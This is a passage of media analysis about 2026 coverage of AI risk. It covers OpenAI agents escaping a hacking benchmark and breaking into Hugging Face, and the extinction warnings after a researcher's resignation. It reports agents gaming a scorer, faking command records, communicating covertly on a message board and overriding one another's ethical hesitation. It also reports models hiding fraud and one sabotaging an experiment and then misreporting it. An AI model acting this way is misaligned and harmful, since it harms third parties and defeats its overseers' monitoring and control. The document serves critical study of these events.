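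heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that the problem was "now considered solved". Kutasov and colleagues had written that they could not rule out harmful behaviour that their tests failed to detect. Fortune (2026) wrote that Claude had "blackmailed users as part of an experiment", and turned the 16 models from several companies into a result about Claude alone. A year of retelling had added victims to a test that never had any. The Next Web was more careful, and used the word "fictional" three times in its first sentence.

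### Other tests in 2026

Researchers kept finding similar behaviour in new set-ups. In April 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that models had schemed to stop people from shutting down other models. He wrote that they did so "spontaneously", the kind of word Summerfield and colleagues had objected to. A second Fortune article (2026) reported that the behaviour became more common when a model had information that other models were present, and quoted the researchers' conclusion that it was "not a distant theoretical concern".

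*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from six developers in invented workplaces. Some helped a user conceal fraud. One secretly undermined an experiment it had objected to, reported that the work had gone normally, and admitted what it had done only under direct questioning. This time the researchers reported more of the test conditions alongside the results. They warned that they had deliberately searched for failures and run each scenario only 20 times per model, and that a low failure rate might mean only that they hadn't found the situations most likely to make that model fail. They also mentioned a case outside any experiment, in which an AI agent published an attack on a programmer to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected.

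## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, July 2026

In July 2026, a test at OpenAI harmed a real company, unlike Anthropic's blackmail test, in which the people were fictional. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software when some of them, without being told to, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets.

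### What the companies reported in July

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An AI system working by itself had entered part of its network, harvested credentials and reached some internal datasets. The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose system it was. It wrote that the attacker had either tricked a commercial model into helping or used a free one with no restrictions.

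Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack, and first tried to do this with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. A chatbot that won't explain how to kill a frozen process has the same fault, though much less is at stake. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own computers instead.

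Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and had left off the filters it uses for customers. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in one of its programs and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to ExploitGym, and broke in to get them.

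### What came out in August

OpenAI disclosed much more in August, first at a security conference and then in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The trouble had started on May 12, during training, when an agent left a note on a shared server asking other agents for a missing file. (An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools.) OpenAI had not given the agents any way to communicate with each other. Over the next few weeks, the agents turned the server into a message board and found ways to reach the internet.

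One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' activity crashed the server on July 4, the leaders who handled the crash did not know how important the message board was. Their repairs happened to wipe it. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had built another board. Over the following days, the agents attacked Hugging Face and then took control of a group of computers in OpenAI's own research network. An alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack, finally prompted an investigation.

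In its first post, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated" and said its own security team had discovered the activity. The post did not mention that agents had been getting out since May, or that staff had seen signs of it.

OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised their findings. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity, and the unreleased model for most of the rest. The groups took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, not the company's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI also chose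 the dates the study covered, a limit that Fortune (2026) reported the day the findings came out.

The agents attacked Hugging Face most often to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Most of them already had the answers, because they had worked out how ExploitGym generates them. But some had read in the paper describing ExploitGym that an answer counts only if the model found it by exploiting the intended flaw, so the agents kept going. OpenAI's version of the scoring program never checked how a model had found its answer, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

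### The first reports

For five days, reporters knew about the attack but not who was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the attack as a milestone in hacking, a shift from people using AI in their attacks to AI running the attack itself.

OpenAI's announcement led news outlets to present the break-in as a case of machines out of control. The Irish Times ran the New York Times' report under the headline *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026), above a line about the incident's "science-fiction potential". The German broadcaster DW used nearly the same words in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* avoided "rogue" but still emphasised that the technology had acted alone.

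Several headlines attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, but the company's post doesn't use it. The post described a "security incident during model evaluation", which reporters replaced with a more vivid word.

Three reports from July 22 show how much the explanations differed. Newsday published an Associated Press story as *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Scientific American published Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026), and CRN, a trade magazine read by companies that sell computer services, published Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026).

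| | AP, in Newsday | Cameron, Scientific American | Alspach, CRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb in the headline | "Blamed" (OpenAI), "going rogue" (the models) | "Admits" (OpenAI), "went rogue" (the agent) | None; the headline calls it an "autonomous hack" |
| Who acted | Two OpenAI models | An OpenAI agent | Two OpenAI models |
| Cause | Models with reduced guardrails went to extremes to cheat on a test | An agent "ran amok" and found an unknown flaw | OpenAI had relaxed restrictions, and its containment and monitoring had fallen behind |
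| Outside experts | A social scientist and a cybersecurity researcher | None | An executive at a computer-services company and an investment analyst |
| Remedy | Stronger guardrails; open models for defenders | OpenAI's promised protections | OpenAI's promised protections; monitoring services |

The AP gave the best explanation, from Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University. He compared the test to locking a student in a room for the weekend with instructions to do bad things. The student gets out, wonders who has the answers and breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. A reader who knew nothing about AI could learn from this that the models were still working on the test when they attacked Hugging Face. Most headlines about Facebook's negotiating bots in 2017 had not explained why the bots behaved as they did.

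Cameron's short article, which Scientific American labelled a developing story, didn't mention cheating, so the agent seemed to have attacked Hugging Face for no reason. The phrase "ran amok" suggests frenzy, while OpenAI had described models that were "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. The two descriptions suggest different remedies, because making software more reliable might guard against random malfunctions, but a more reliable agent with the same goal might still have broken in, and faster.

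Alspach's remedy suited CRN's readers. He quoted one executive, Chris Cagnazzi of Presidio, who called the incident "extremely scary" and said such events create "a tremendous amount of opportunity" for companies that help customers monitor their AI.

### Security failure, negligence or misalignment

The incident was easy to cover as a security story because it involved a break-in, stolen credentials and a victim. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) stressed that models were getting better at complex attacks, particularly with their safeguards removed. In The Record, a cybersecurity news site, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also raised questions of liability and disclosure. It noted that Hugging Face had already reported the breach to law enforcement and that nobody knew whether the company would withdraw the complaint.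 Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Other reporters treated the break-in as a story about OpenAI's conduct. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that executives at other AI companies wanted OpenAI to release more details, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had "dodged questions" from journalists. Three days later, Wilkins (2026) wrote in Futurism's *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* that holes were forming in the company's account. The Decoder pointed out that at least a week had passed between the first known sign of trouble and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible.

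In fact it had been about ten weeks. The best evidence of negligence came from OpenAI itself in August. The company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Reporters could not have known this in July, so the first stories relied on an account that left out the company's most embarrassing mistakes.

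The July news reports developed the misalignment frame least. Cameron and Alspach both quoted OpenAI's sentence about the need to strengthen its models' "alignment", but neither explained the term. It appeared in a list with better monitoring, so a reader could take it for another security measure.

OpenAI was much more direct in August, when it named misalignment as a cause and described four kinds. The agents cheated, kept trying when a task looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI illustrated the cheating with the boat that circled a lagoon collecting points in 2016. It also found that a training run that contributed to the unreleased model had rewarded attempts at complex cheating, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. The agents then had plenty of reason to cheat on the test, because 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks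 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

Each frame leaves part of the incident unexplained. Security flaws explain how the agents got out, but not why they were trying to. Misalignment explains why they tried, but not why OpenAI restarted the tests after one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission. Blaming the company's carelessness does little to show what a more careful company would have to change in training.

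The frames also overlap, because a company that rewards cheating during training, even by accident, is responsible for a model that cheats. If OpenAI only strengthened its containment, its agents would still test it for weaknesses. The changes it announced in August included training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help.

### The dispute over "rogue" and "escape"

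By early August, Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own, and the Washington Post's editorial board objected to calling any of them "escapes". The board proposed "lab leak" instead, as quoted in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*. It argued that "escape" suggests an actor that "wanted out and schemed past its keepers", while "leak" puts the responsibility on the people who failed to prevent it. The Post's newsroom did not adopt the advice. On August 10 it published *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), according to CSET, the Georgetown research centre, one of whose experts the article quoted.

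The board was right about the motive. The agents got onto the internet because it might help with the test, and nothing in either investigation suggests that they were seeking freedom. A reader who pictures a prison escape will misunderstand why it happened.

But "leak" is misleading about the method. It suggests that someone left a hole open, which is roughly what happened at two other companies. Transformer reported that a Meta model had hacked into a company because an outside evaluator had reportedly set up the test environment incorrectly, and that Anthropic had disclosed the same fault. OpenAI's environment also had flaws, but its models had to find them, combine them and find new ones after the repairs. Shea-Blymyer told the AP that the model "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". OpenAI's August account likewise warned of "dangerous actions that no human directed".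 A milder word can hide this autonomy, which made the incident different from an ordinary accident with dangerous software.

Transformer quoted an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" comparing such systems to living things that might copy themselves and, if conditions were bad enough, become "digital infections". This comparison avoids both problems, because a virus that gets out of a laboratory doesn't want anything, but it spreads without anyone's help, and people still blame the laboratory. The comparison goes further than the evidence, though, since neither investigation reported agents copying the model itself onto other companies' computers.

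"Break-in" may be the best plain word for what the agents did to Hugging Face, because it doesn't imply that they wanted freedom or that someone merely left a system unsecured.

### Whether human-like language shifts the blame

The argument over "escape" was part of a wider complaint that describing machines as if they were people lets companies avoid responsibility. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the AP that talk of an AI agent acting on its own took some of the pressure off OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said.

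Cools was right about the safeguards, and the August disclosures added more human decisions to the list. But he also said that the AI had "followed specific instructions" in its prompt, which the agents' records contradict. The instructions did encourage hacking, but one agent wrote that they were to exploit the target program, "not external HF", meaning Hugging Face. If his account were accurate, OpenAI could have solved the problem by writing a better prompt.

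Later critics of the coverage sometimes made a similar mistake. In October, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argued that journalists had accepted the industry's story about powerful agents. It said that reporting since July had shown the agents were "not properly restricted", rather than "cheating" or "hacking". That was true of the restrictions, but the agents also used stolen credentials to enter another company's servers, which is hacking by any normal definition. Higgins's suspicion of the industry's motives is more reasonable, since OpenAI's July post described a serious failure but also invited security teams to apply for access to its models.

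It is less clear that human-like language makes readers blame companies less. People can say that a dog escaped and bit someone and still hold its owner responsible. Senator Chris Murphy put "escaped" in quotation marks in a post about the incident, then criticised OpenAI for being flippant and President Trump for protecting the industry from regulation. Many of the "rogue" headlines had OpenAI as their subject. The effect probably depends on whether the rest of the story reports what the company did. A story that follows "the agent ran amok" with only the company's promises gives readers little reason to blame anyone.

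Critics objected most strongly to language that went well beyond what anyone had observed. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) carried a summary saying that OpenAI's technology "has a mind of its own". At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described three "secret AI civilizations" that had risen and fallen inside OpenAI. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quoted a reply from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" but called Patel's language dangerously misleading.

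The word "civilization" suggests lasting institutions and a shared purpose. The agents divided up work and called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", but they also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI described the swarm as less than a coherent intelligence, although it too used human terms, writing that one agent "forgot its initial qualms".

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* advised reporters on how to avoid hyping the supposed humanity of machines. But reporters would lose information if they dropped all language that makes machines sound human. "The agents were looking for a way to fool the scorer" describes a goal that helps explain what the agents did next, and anyone can check it against the transcripts. "A mind of its own" doesn't explain the behavior or give readers a claim to check. The advice therefore applies better to words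 about feelings and selfhood than to words about goals.

By September, when new extinction warnings were in the news, discussion of blame had turned to the companies giving the warnings. In the Salon article *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine*, Galbraith (2026) asked whether companies that warn about their models' dangers should be the ones to handle those dangers.

### What alignment researchers thought it showed

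For people who had worried about misalignment for years, the incident settled whether the problem was clear enough to work on. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, conceded that sceptics may once have had a point that such problems were hard to work on before they became clear, but wrote that "the problem is now extremely clear". Critics had dismissed the blackmail test as a story that researchers had written to provoke bad behaviour, but that objection did not apply here because OpenAI had not designed ExploitGym to tempt a model into attacking an outside company.

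The incident is weaker evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. OpenAI later built a test of how likely the agents were to attack the computers around them during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and tool set-up of ordinary ChatGPT. That is reassuring about chatbots, but less so about internal tests, where companies run their newest models with the fewest restrictions.

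Joshua Achiam, who used to work at OpenAI, saw a different underlying problem. He wrote, in a comment on AI cyberweapons in general, that people had built civilisation's software on code full of undiscovered flaws. Better software would have made the break-in harder, but it wouldn't have given the agents a reason to stay within their task.

METR and Redwood's findings support the view that this was real misalignment but not the most dangerous kind. The agents cheated to get a score and apparently had no plan beyond the test. They tried hard to fool the scoring program, even recruiting "sacrificial" agents to end their own runs and report back on how the program worked, but they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the record of a command it ran, but all the fakes the investigators saw were tests that any reader would have noticed.

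Alignment researchers worry most about a model that pursues its own goal over a long period and hides this from the people who could correct it. These agents wrote down what they were doing as they did it, and sometimes recorded doubts. Some declined to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't."

The incident was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because OpenAI was able to stop the tests once it understood what was happening. The company called the incident a "warning shot", a sign that today's models are capable enough for one to happen.

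A narrow goal still led the agents to break into another company, and their objections did not always last. One agent paused because it reasoned that it should not harm real systems without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training models to work in teams. A company that tested only one agent at a time might have seen the hesitation without learning that a short message from another agent could overcome it.

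The reassuring findings also depend heavily on what the agents wrote. Investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to determine that they rarely deceived people, but a model that concealed its aims well would leave much the same record as one with nothing to hide. METR and Redwood's data came almost entirely from one week, although agents had used message boards since May and continued to attack OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The Decoder reported that after the incident METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. METR had not been able to conduct one itself because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover why the safeguards had failed.

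## Extinction warnings on network news, September 2026

A week after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The press covered it mostly as technology news. Six weeks later, one researcher's resignation set off a series of events that put human extinction at the top of American television's evening news.

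### The July letter

All the signatories worked at companies that build the most advanced models. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on July 28, the first day. akrolsmir's saved copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 signed anonymously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed by name, and both companies endorsed the letter.

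The letter warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing this process, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown "ever becomes necessary". CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) got this wrong in its headline and first sentence, then described the request correctly in the next paragraph.

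The July letter described how people might lose control but didn't mention that anyone might die, whereas the one-sentence statement of May 2023 had named extinction without giving a cause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought this was a sensible compromise to get so many signatures. He also quoted Nate Soares, who called the letter "softpedaling". Soares pointed out that a reader could take a phrase like "address emerging risks" to mean better test security, while a signatory could mean preventing the end of humanity.

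### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was much blunter. On September 8, Coxon, 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there, and before that at OpenAI, on the early stage of training models. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also accused AI executives of toning down their fears when they spoke to the press. If that is true, earlier coverage was mild partly because reporters' best sources understated their fears.

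Evan Hubinger, who had called Bing's chatbot misaligned in 2023 and now led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at "greater than 10%" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026) also quoted Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, who wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

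Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. He told Mills (2026), for the Axios story *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

### The call for a slowdown reaches television

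The story spread beyond technology news. TMZ, a celebrity gossip site, covered Coxon's interview with Anderson Cooper in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). On September 12 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Sam Altman and Elon Musk also backed calls to slow down, as Samrat X and Sharma (2026) noted in *The men building AI want us to fear it*.

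On Monday, September 14, Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that the country's leading AI developers were calling for a slowdown. That evening, ABC and NBC both led their newscasts with the story. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for a conservative media-monitoring group, Bonilla (2026) thought that only CBS had let viewers decide for themselves.

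President Trump called the fears a "hoax" the same day, according to the Associated Press. On September 15, David Muir began ABC's *World News Tonight* with Trump "rejecting the new and dire warnings about AI", even as three rival companies agreed that it was time to slow down. Muir attributed the estimate of more than 10% to "a former AI researcher", but it came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. The mistake left out the most newsworthy fact about the estimate, which was that a company's own head of alignment research had given it in public.

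Not all television coverage was alarmed. Fox News defended the AI industry, according to Decoding Fox News (2026), a newsletter critical of the network, whose author watched 20 hours of its programming that week.

### What 169 million views measure

Coxon's first post had 115 million views by the evening of September 9 and 169 million by September 13, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026). When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained about "shiny products", his post got 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got about one million.

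X counts a view when a signed-in user sees a post, and one person can account for several views. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people saw Coxon's post, let alone how many read all seven, understood them or believed them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, first reported the figure as views, then as "over 100 million accounts".

Coxon's post got about one repost per 1,000 views, compared with about one per 200 for Sharma's in its first two days. This suggests that the two posts had different audiences. Sharma's probably reached mostly people who already followed the subject, while X showed Coxon's to a great many who didn't. The 169 million views are therefore good evidence that the warning spread unusually widely, but poor evidence that people agreed with it, which only a survey could show.

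### Why this warning spread

Journalists offered several explanations for the difference, and the earlier warnings allow a rough test of them.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | July letter, 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After news of the Hugging Face break-in | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public opinion on data centres | Hardly an issue | Turning against them | Mostly opposed | Mostly opposed |
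| Prominent support from current staff | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions human extinction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million | No comparable count | 169 million |

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggested that the Hugging Face break-in had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong. That probably helped the September warnings get attention. When Guthrie asked Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic how worried people should be, he answered "Extremely worried" and described the break-in. But the July letter came out a week after OpenAI's announcement, when the news was fresher, and drew far less attention.

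Support from Coxon's colleagues also made a difference, because it is hard to dismiss someone as a disgruntled former employee when senior people who still work there agree. paddo considers this the main reason the post spread. The July letter also complicates this explanation, since over a thousand current employees backed it. Soares would say the trouble was that the letter didn't plainly state that AI might kill everyone. But plain speaking wasn't enough by itself either. The 2023 statement used the word "extinction", had famous signatories and made headlines, but the alarm faded.

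Lichtenberg looked instead at anger over data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. Polls first found majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented the industry may have been more willing to believe the worst about it. But someone can oppose a data centre because of the electricity bill without thinking about extinction, and most people already opposed data centres when the July letter appeared.

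Lichtenberg also described what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and then repeat it to others. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones. The idea explains how a post can grow from ten million views to a hundred million with no new evidence, but not why this post took off and Sharma's didn't, except by luck. It can also be applied after the fact to almost anything popular.

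The attention was partly luck, but it was also partly planned. paddo reported that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. People who leave a job with something to say often arrange publicity in advance, and doing so doesn't make their message false.

Mowshowitz saw a different kind of cascade among the researchers, in which people who already held a view in private became willing to state it once others had. From outside, this looks much like people copying each other, but copying makes agreement look wider than it is, while speaking up reveals agreement that was already there. Hubinger had worried about misalignment in public for years, so his reply fits Mowshowitz's account. Many of the millions of people who saw the post lacked his background in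 the subject, so copying probably describes them better.

### Where the 10% came from

Two similar phrases caused much confusion. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", meaning about 2030, and Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", meaning by about 2036. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's 10% would be about 4% by the end of 2030. Even paddo, who quoted Hubinger correctly, summarised the estimate as over 10% "this decade".

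Few reports explained what sort of number it was. Nolan compared it with the medians of 5% and 10% from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which were unchanged in 2023. But those questions also covered disempowerment and set no ten-year limit. Someone who gives 10% for the next decade alone is much more worried than someone who gives the same figure with no time limit.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* was more helpful. It explained that people inside an AI company may use such a figure as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear a safety warning. It compared this to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

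The comparison shows why people were shocked, but an aircraft maker can base its estimates on millions of flights. There is no such record for superintelligent machines, so an estimate like Hubinger's has to rest on judgement. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that it then escapes human control, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if it does. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance that everyone dies. A colleague who sets each of the three probabilities 20 percentage points higher gets about 29%, and one who sets each 20 points lower gets about 2%.

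These three steps are an illustration, not Hubinger's own reasoning. They show how people who disagree only moderately at each step can reach very different estimates, and what a reporter might have asked him. Viewers who heard only "10%" could not tell which step they doubted.

Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was in some ways better material for a reporter than his percentage, because it concerned the company's current work and others there could confirm or dispute it. Stanciuc (2026) included the admission in the summary at the top of an early report, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, while Muir's introduction on ABC used the percentage.

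### How people might lose control

The September coverage explained one kind of cause well, the attitudes of people inside the AI companies. Coxon had said that Anthropic was racing to be first because it believed nobody else would act responsibly, and that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. This account was easy to follow and gave reporters people to hold responsible.

It was harder to explain why the machines might get out of control. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) quoted Coxon as saying that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". He made the comparison himself, whereas in 2015 journalists had brought the Terminator into a story about a letter that didn't mention it.

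The break-in at Hugging Face was a better example, but it only partly explains how AI could cause extinction. The agents were trying to get a higher score and had no larger plan, and OpenAI was able to stop them. Viewers need to know what might change, and Axios explained most of this in a few sentences. A more capable system might deceive the people monitoring it, copy itself and resist being shut down, and if AI starts to improve AI, the systems could become too capable for anyone to check. Axios also quoted Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board that week and expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence built without better alignment. Nolan, too, explained the idea of AI that builds its own successors.

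Anyone could therefore find the explanation within days, but the "Doomsday warning!" at the top of a breakfast programme reached people who had not looked for it.

### Which researchers disagreed

Muir introduced the story as a dispute between the president and the AI companies. The dispute was real news, but it is a misleading guide to the scientific disagreement. Viewers could believe the warnings because they distrusted Trump, or doubt them because they distrusted technology companies, and neither reason has anything to do with AI.

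Some researchers doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence soon, some expect alignment to improve along with capability, and some accept that there is a risk but consider other harms more pressing. The University College London survey, in which few answers named existential risk, could have helped reporters cover these disagreements. It included researchers in more than 90 countries, as Karanam, one of its authors, pointed out, whereas nearly everyone quoted in September worked for, or had just left, one of a few American companies. Marks wrote that the more senior people at AI developers were, the more they worried. That may be because they know more, or because people who take the idea of superintelligence seriously are the ones who join such companies and rise in them.

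The doubters mostly appeared in opinion columns. Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, because most of their predictions have been wrong. Franzen (2026) was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people, as he wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Ball's argument is a fair reason not to treat Hubinger's job title as proof. But only insiders can say whether their company has a plan, and Hubinger was admitting a weakness on that point.

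### What a slowdown would involve

By the middle of September, "slowdown" could refer to any of these proposals:

| | What they proposed | Would companies stop improving their models? |
|---|---|---|
| The July letter | Develop tools for slowing automated AI research later | Not now |
| Pachocki | Companies slow down voluntarily, perhaps with binding rules for all | No, but they would go more slowly |
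| Coxon | Possibly a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities | Yes, for a time |
| Amodei | Companies and countries coordinate the pace, with more outside observers | No |

Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about the remedy, and a report that both men wanted AI to slow down left out most of this difference. The companies had not stopped training models, despite the warnings. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, although it and Anthropic had both paused some training while they investigated their models' break-ins.

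Each of these plans raises practical questions that reporters could have asked its proponents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had explained in July that a company that slows down alone may fall behind. If the companies agree to slow down together, they may break antitrust laws against collusion, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned when he signed the letter. An agreement with China would need some way to check that nobody was secretly training a larger model. The July letter asked for tools because nobody can answer these questions yet, so its request described the problem better than the word "slowdown" did.

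### What the critics got right

Karl Bode, a technology journalist, was the angriest critic. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that Coxon and others had offered "zero evidence" and that the press had helped the industry exaggerate its products. He thought the real story was corporate power and political corruption, and that news organisations avoid it because their owners benefit from both.

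He was right that Coxon revealed very little. Forlini, who was more sympathetic, also complained that the posts contained no documents, examples or advice for the public. Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, but Ian Krietzberg of Puck News objected that he wasn't blowing the whistle on anything. The word suggests secret wrongdoing, and Coxon had described a widely shared belief. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a value that might approach $2 trillion, which revived the usual suspicion that frightening talk is advertising, although Coxon had given up his own stake in the sale.

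Bode's account of the warning itself is much less reliable. He wrote that the press had told people that software had become aware and was about to kill everyone. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about future systems, and their argument didn't depend on AI being conscious. Part of their case, that companies can't yet make their models do as intended, had some evidence behind it. Outside investigators had documented that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack nobody had asked for. That falls far short of showing that such models will kill everyone, and the September reports would have been better if they had separated the two claims.

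It also isn't clear that talk of extinction distracts people from corporate power. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, used the warnings to ask why private companies should have so much control over the future. Bode's point about airtime is stronger, because a newscast that spends its opening minutes on extinction has fewer left for pollution or lost jobs.

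From the right, Fox News media columnist Graham (2026) accused the networks in *BROADCAST BIAS* of panic and of broadcasting "Forecasts, not facts". "Doomsday warning!" deserves some of that criticism. But newscasts report forecasts of hurricanes and recessions all the time, and it was a fact that the heads of competing companies were asking to slow down their own industry. Graham's complaint would have been stronger if he had asked what the forecasts were based on.

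Hugh Linehan's criticism was the mildest and perhaps the most accurate. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in the Irish Times, Linehan (2026) found that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". On November 10 WIRED tried to provide some answers by asking ten experts what the real nightmares were, and said in its headline that the AI safety debate had "lost the plot". One of the experts, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, contrasted real safety concerns with unsubstantiated claims about extinction, according to the institute's *Press* page. She pointed to the established methods that engineers use to assess risk. Those methods would improve on a bare 10% figure, but they work best where engineers can list the ways a system might fail, and OpenAI's agents had just failed in several ways that nobody had listed.

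Axios made the best case for the coverage. Hubinger's view was not new. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, Musk had put it as high as 20%, and Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". If the people who build a technology have held such views for years, the public is entitled to know, even if the news comes late and from a breakfast show. Forlini noticed the change when an arts reporter in her group chat asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse.

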